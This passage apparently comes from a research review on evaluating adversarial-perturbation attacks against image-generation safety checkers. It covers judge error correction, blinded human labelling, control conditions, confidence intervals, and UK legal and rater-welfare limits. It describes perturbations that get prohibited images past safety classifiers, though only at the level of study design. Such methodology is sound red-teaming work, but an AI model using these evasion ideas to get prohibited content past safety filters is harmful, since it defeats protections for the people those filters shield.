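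A serious risk in studies of adversarial perturbations is that a change that hides prohibited content from the safety classifier may also hide it from a similar model used to judge the images. Suppose 80% of the images are prohibited both with and without the perturbation. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would flag 74% of the unperturbed images. If its sensitivity fell to 0.5 on the perturbed images, it would flag 42% of them. Researchers would conclude that the perturbation had destroyed much of the content, when it had only made the judge miss more of it.

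A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different attack success rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, both with a true success rate of 50%. It reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other because its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. The researchers recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and attack.

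The correction also depends on how accurately those error rates are estimated. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the true rate that includes the uncertainty in both error rates and in the measured rate. Suppose a judge examined 200 pictures and classified 50% as prohibited, and researchers estimated its sensitivity as 0.8 and its specificity as 0.9 from 50 prohibited and 50 permitted pictures labelled by people. The paper's method gives an interval of about 43% to 73% for the true rate. The usual interval for the uncorrected 50% would be 43% to 57%, which looks more precise only because it assumes the judge makes no errors.

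*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that a weak judge makes the estimate unstable. In the first case above, the formula's denominator is 0.7, so a one-point error in the measured rate shifts the result by 1.4 points. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the denominator is 0.4, and the same error shifts the result by 2.5 points.

The calibration pictures, which people label to estimate the judge's errors, also have to resemble the pictures in the test. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction goes wrong if a judge makes more mistakes on certain kinds of content and researchers estimate its error rates on a convenient sample. The accepted pictures in an attack study are atypical, because every prohibited one has already fooled a classifier. A sensitivity measured on ordinary prohibited pictures will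 probably be too high for them.

Even a careful correction can overshoot. In a study of language models, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting the measurements for two conditions separately reduced the difference between them from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2. The reference rater, itself a language model, found a difference of 7.0 points.

### A sound protocol

A good study starts with a written policy that defines prohibited content by what a picture shows. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) found that multimodal models judge poorly under vague rules such as "should not depict sexual images", and do better when the rules are objective. People would presumably also agree with each other more often under objective rules. The policy should cover difficult cases, such as paintings and partly obscured content, before anyone sees the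 results.

The raters should not know whether a picture comes from the attack or a control, or whether the checker accepted it. *Decoupled Safety Control* hid the method from its raters. At least two people should label each picture independently, so the study can report the success rate under both a strict and a lenient rule for disagreements.

The controls have to separate the effect of the perturbation from the checker's ordinary errors and from the effect of repeated attempts. The following comparison would do this for an attack on an uploaded picture.

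| Upload | Outputs per target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | One | Measures ordinary false negatives |
| Unperturbed | As many as the attack uses | Measures the gain from retrying alone |
| With random noise of the same size | As many as the attack uses | Measures the effect of an arbitrary change |
| Perturbed | One | Measures the attack without retrying |
| Perturbed | The attack's full number | Measures the complete attack |

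When the perturbation makes the generator draw the prohibited content, as in Mirage, an unperturbed upload is useless as a control because it would produce a harmless picture. The right control is a perturbation optimized for the same target but not to evade the checker, tested with the same number of attempts and new starting noise each time.

Any automated judge should use a different encoder from the checker and from the models used to compute the attack. People should label a random sample from every condition to measure the judge's errors. Labeling only a sample also means they view less disturbing material. If a judge with the error rates in the first example scores thousands of pictures, labeling about 110 of them, half prohibited and half permitted, reduces the uncertainty to roughly ten points either way.

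The intervals should reflect the number of independent targets, not the number of pictures. For Zhang and colleagues' 100 successes from ten originals, the lower bound of the 95% interval would be 96% if the results were independent, but 72% if the variants of each original always succeeded or failed together. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly argues that the wide intervals of small safety tests make comparisons unreliable. Researchers should also decide in advance how many attempts to make, how to combine the results and which judge to use, because *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that these choices can change the conclusions from a single benchmark.

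No published benchmark seems to combine all of these elements for perturbed images. The recent studies that check their judges against human ratings mostly evaluate generators and defences against prompts, while the perturbation studies have relied on small human panels or automated detectors. Filling this gap would mainly require labelling and controls, with no need for a new attack.

### Legal and welfare limits

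Researchers cannot lawfully collect or generate every kind of picture that a checker should block. The ethics board that reviewed the study by Qu and colleagues had no objection as long as annotators did not see images that are illegal to view or own, such as child sexual abuse material. The dataset contained no such images. Results for other sexual content therefore can't show how well a checker detects the most serious category.

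Creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been an offence in the UK since 6 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). A researcher testing an editing service therefore cannot simply upload photographs of real people and ask for nudity. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using pictures of synthetic people.

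PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that since 6 November 2026 it has been an offence to possess or publish certain kinds of pornographic images, including AI-generated ones that a reasonable person would take to show real people. The law applies in England and Wales, and possession includes saved files and cloud storage, as IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* reports. An experiment that saves every output would keep any such image, and a generator can produce one unexpectedly. The Act provides a defence for people with a legitimate reason, but the accused must prove it, so a research team would need legal advice and a deletion plan before starting.

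Labelling can also harm the people who do it. Qu and colleagues share their dataset only on request and for research, and they did all the labelling themselves to avoid exposing others. As a result, the raters knew the study's hypotheses. Outside raters who have agreed to the work could judge the pictures blind, protected by blurred previews, limited sessions and the right to stop.

Researchers can study many questions with a harmless substitute, by setting up a checker to block an ordinary object, such as a bicycle, and testing whether a perturbation gets pictures of bicycles accepted. Raters would agree on nearly every picture, and the team could share the complete data. Such an experiment can measure how much content survives when the latent is perturbed, whether retrying explains an attack's success and how often an automated judge makes the same errors as the checker. It can't measure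 the success rate for nudity or violence, because that depends on the checker's training, how close those pictures lie to its threshold and what the generator can draw. Measuring that rate would still require a smaller test with lawful pictures from the real category.
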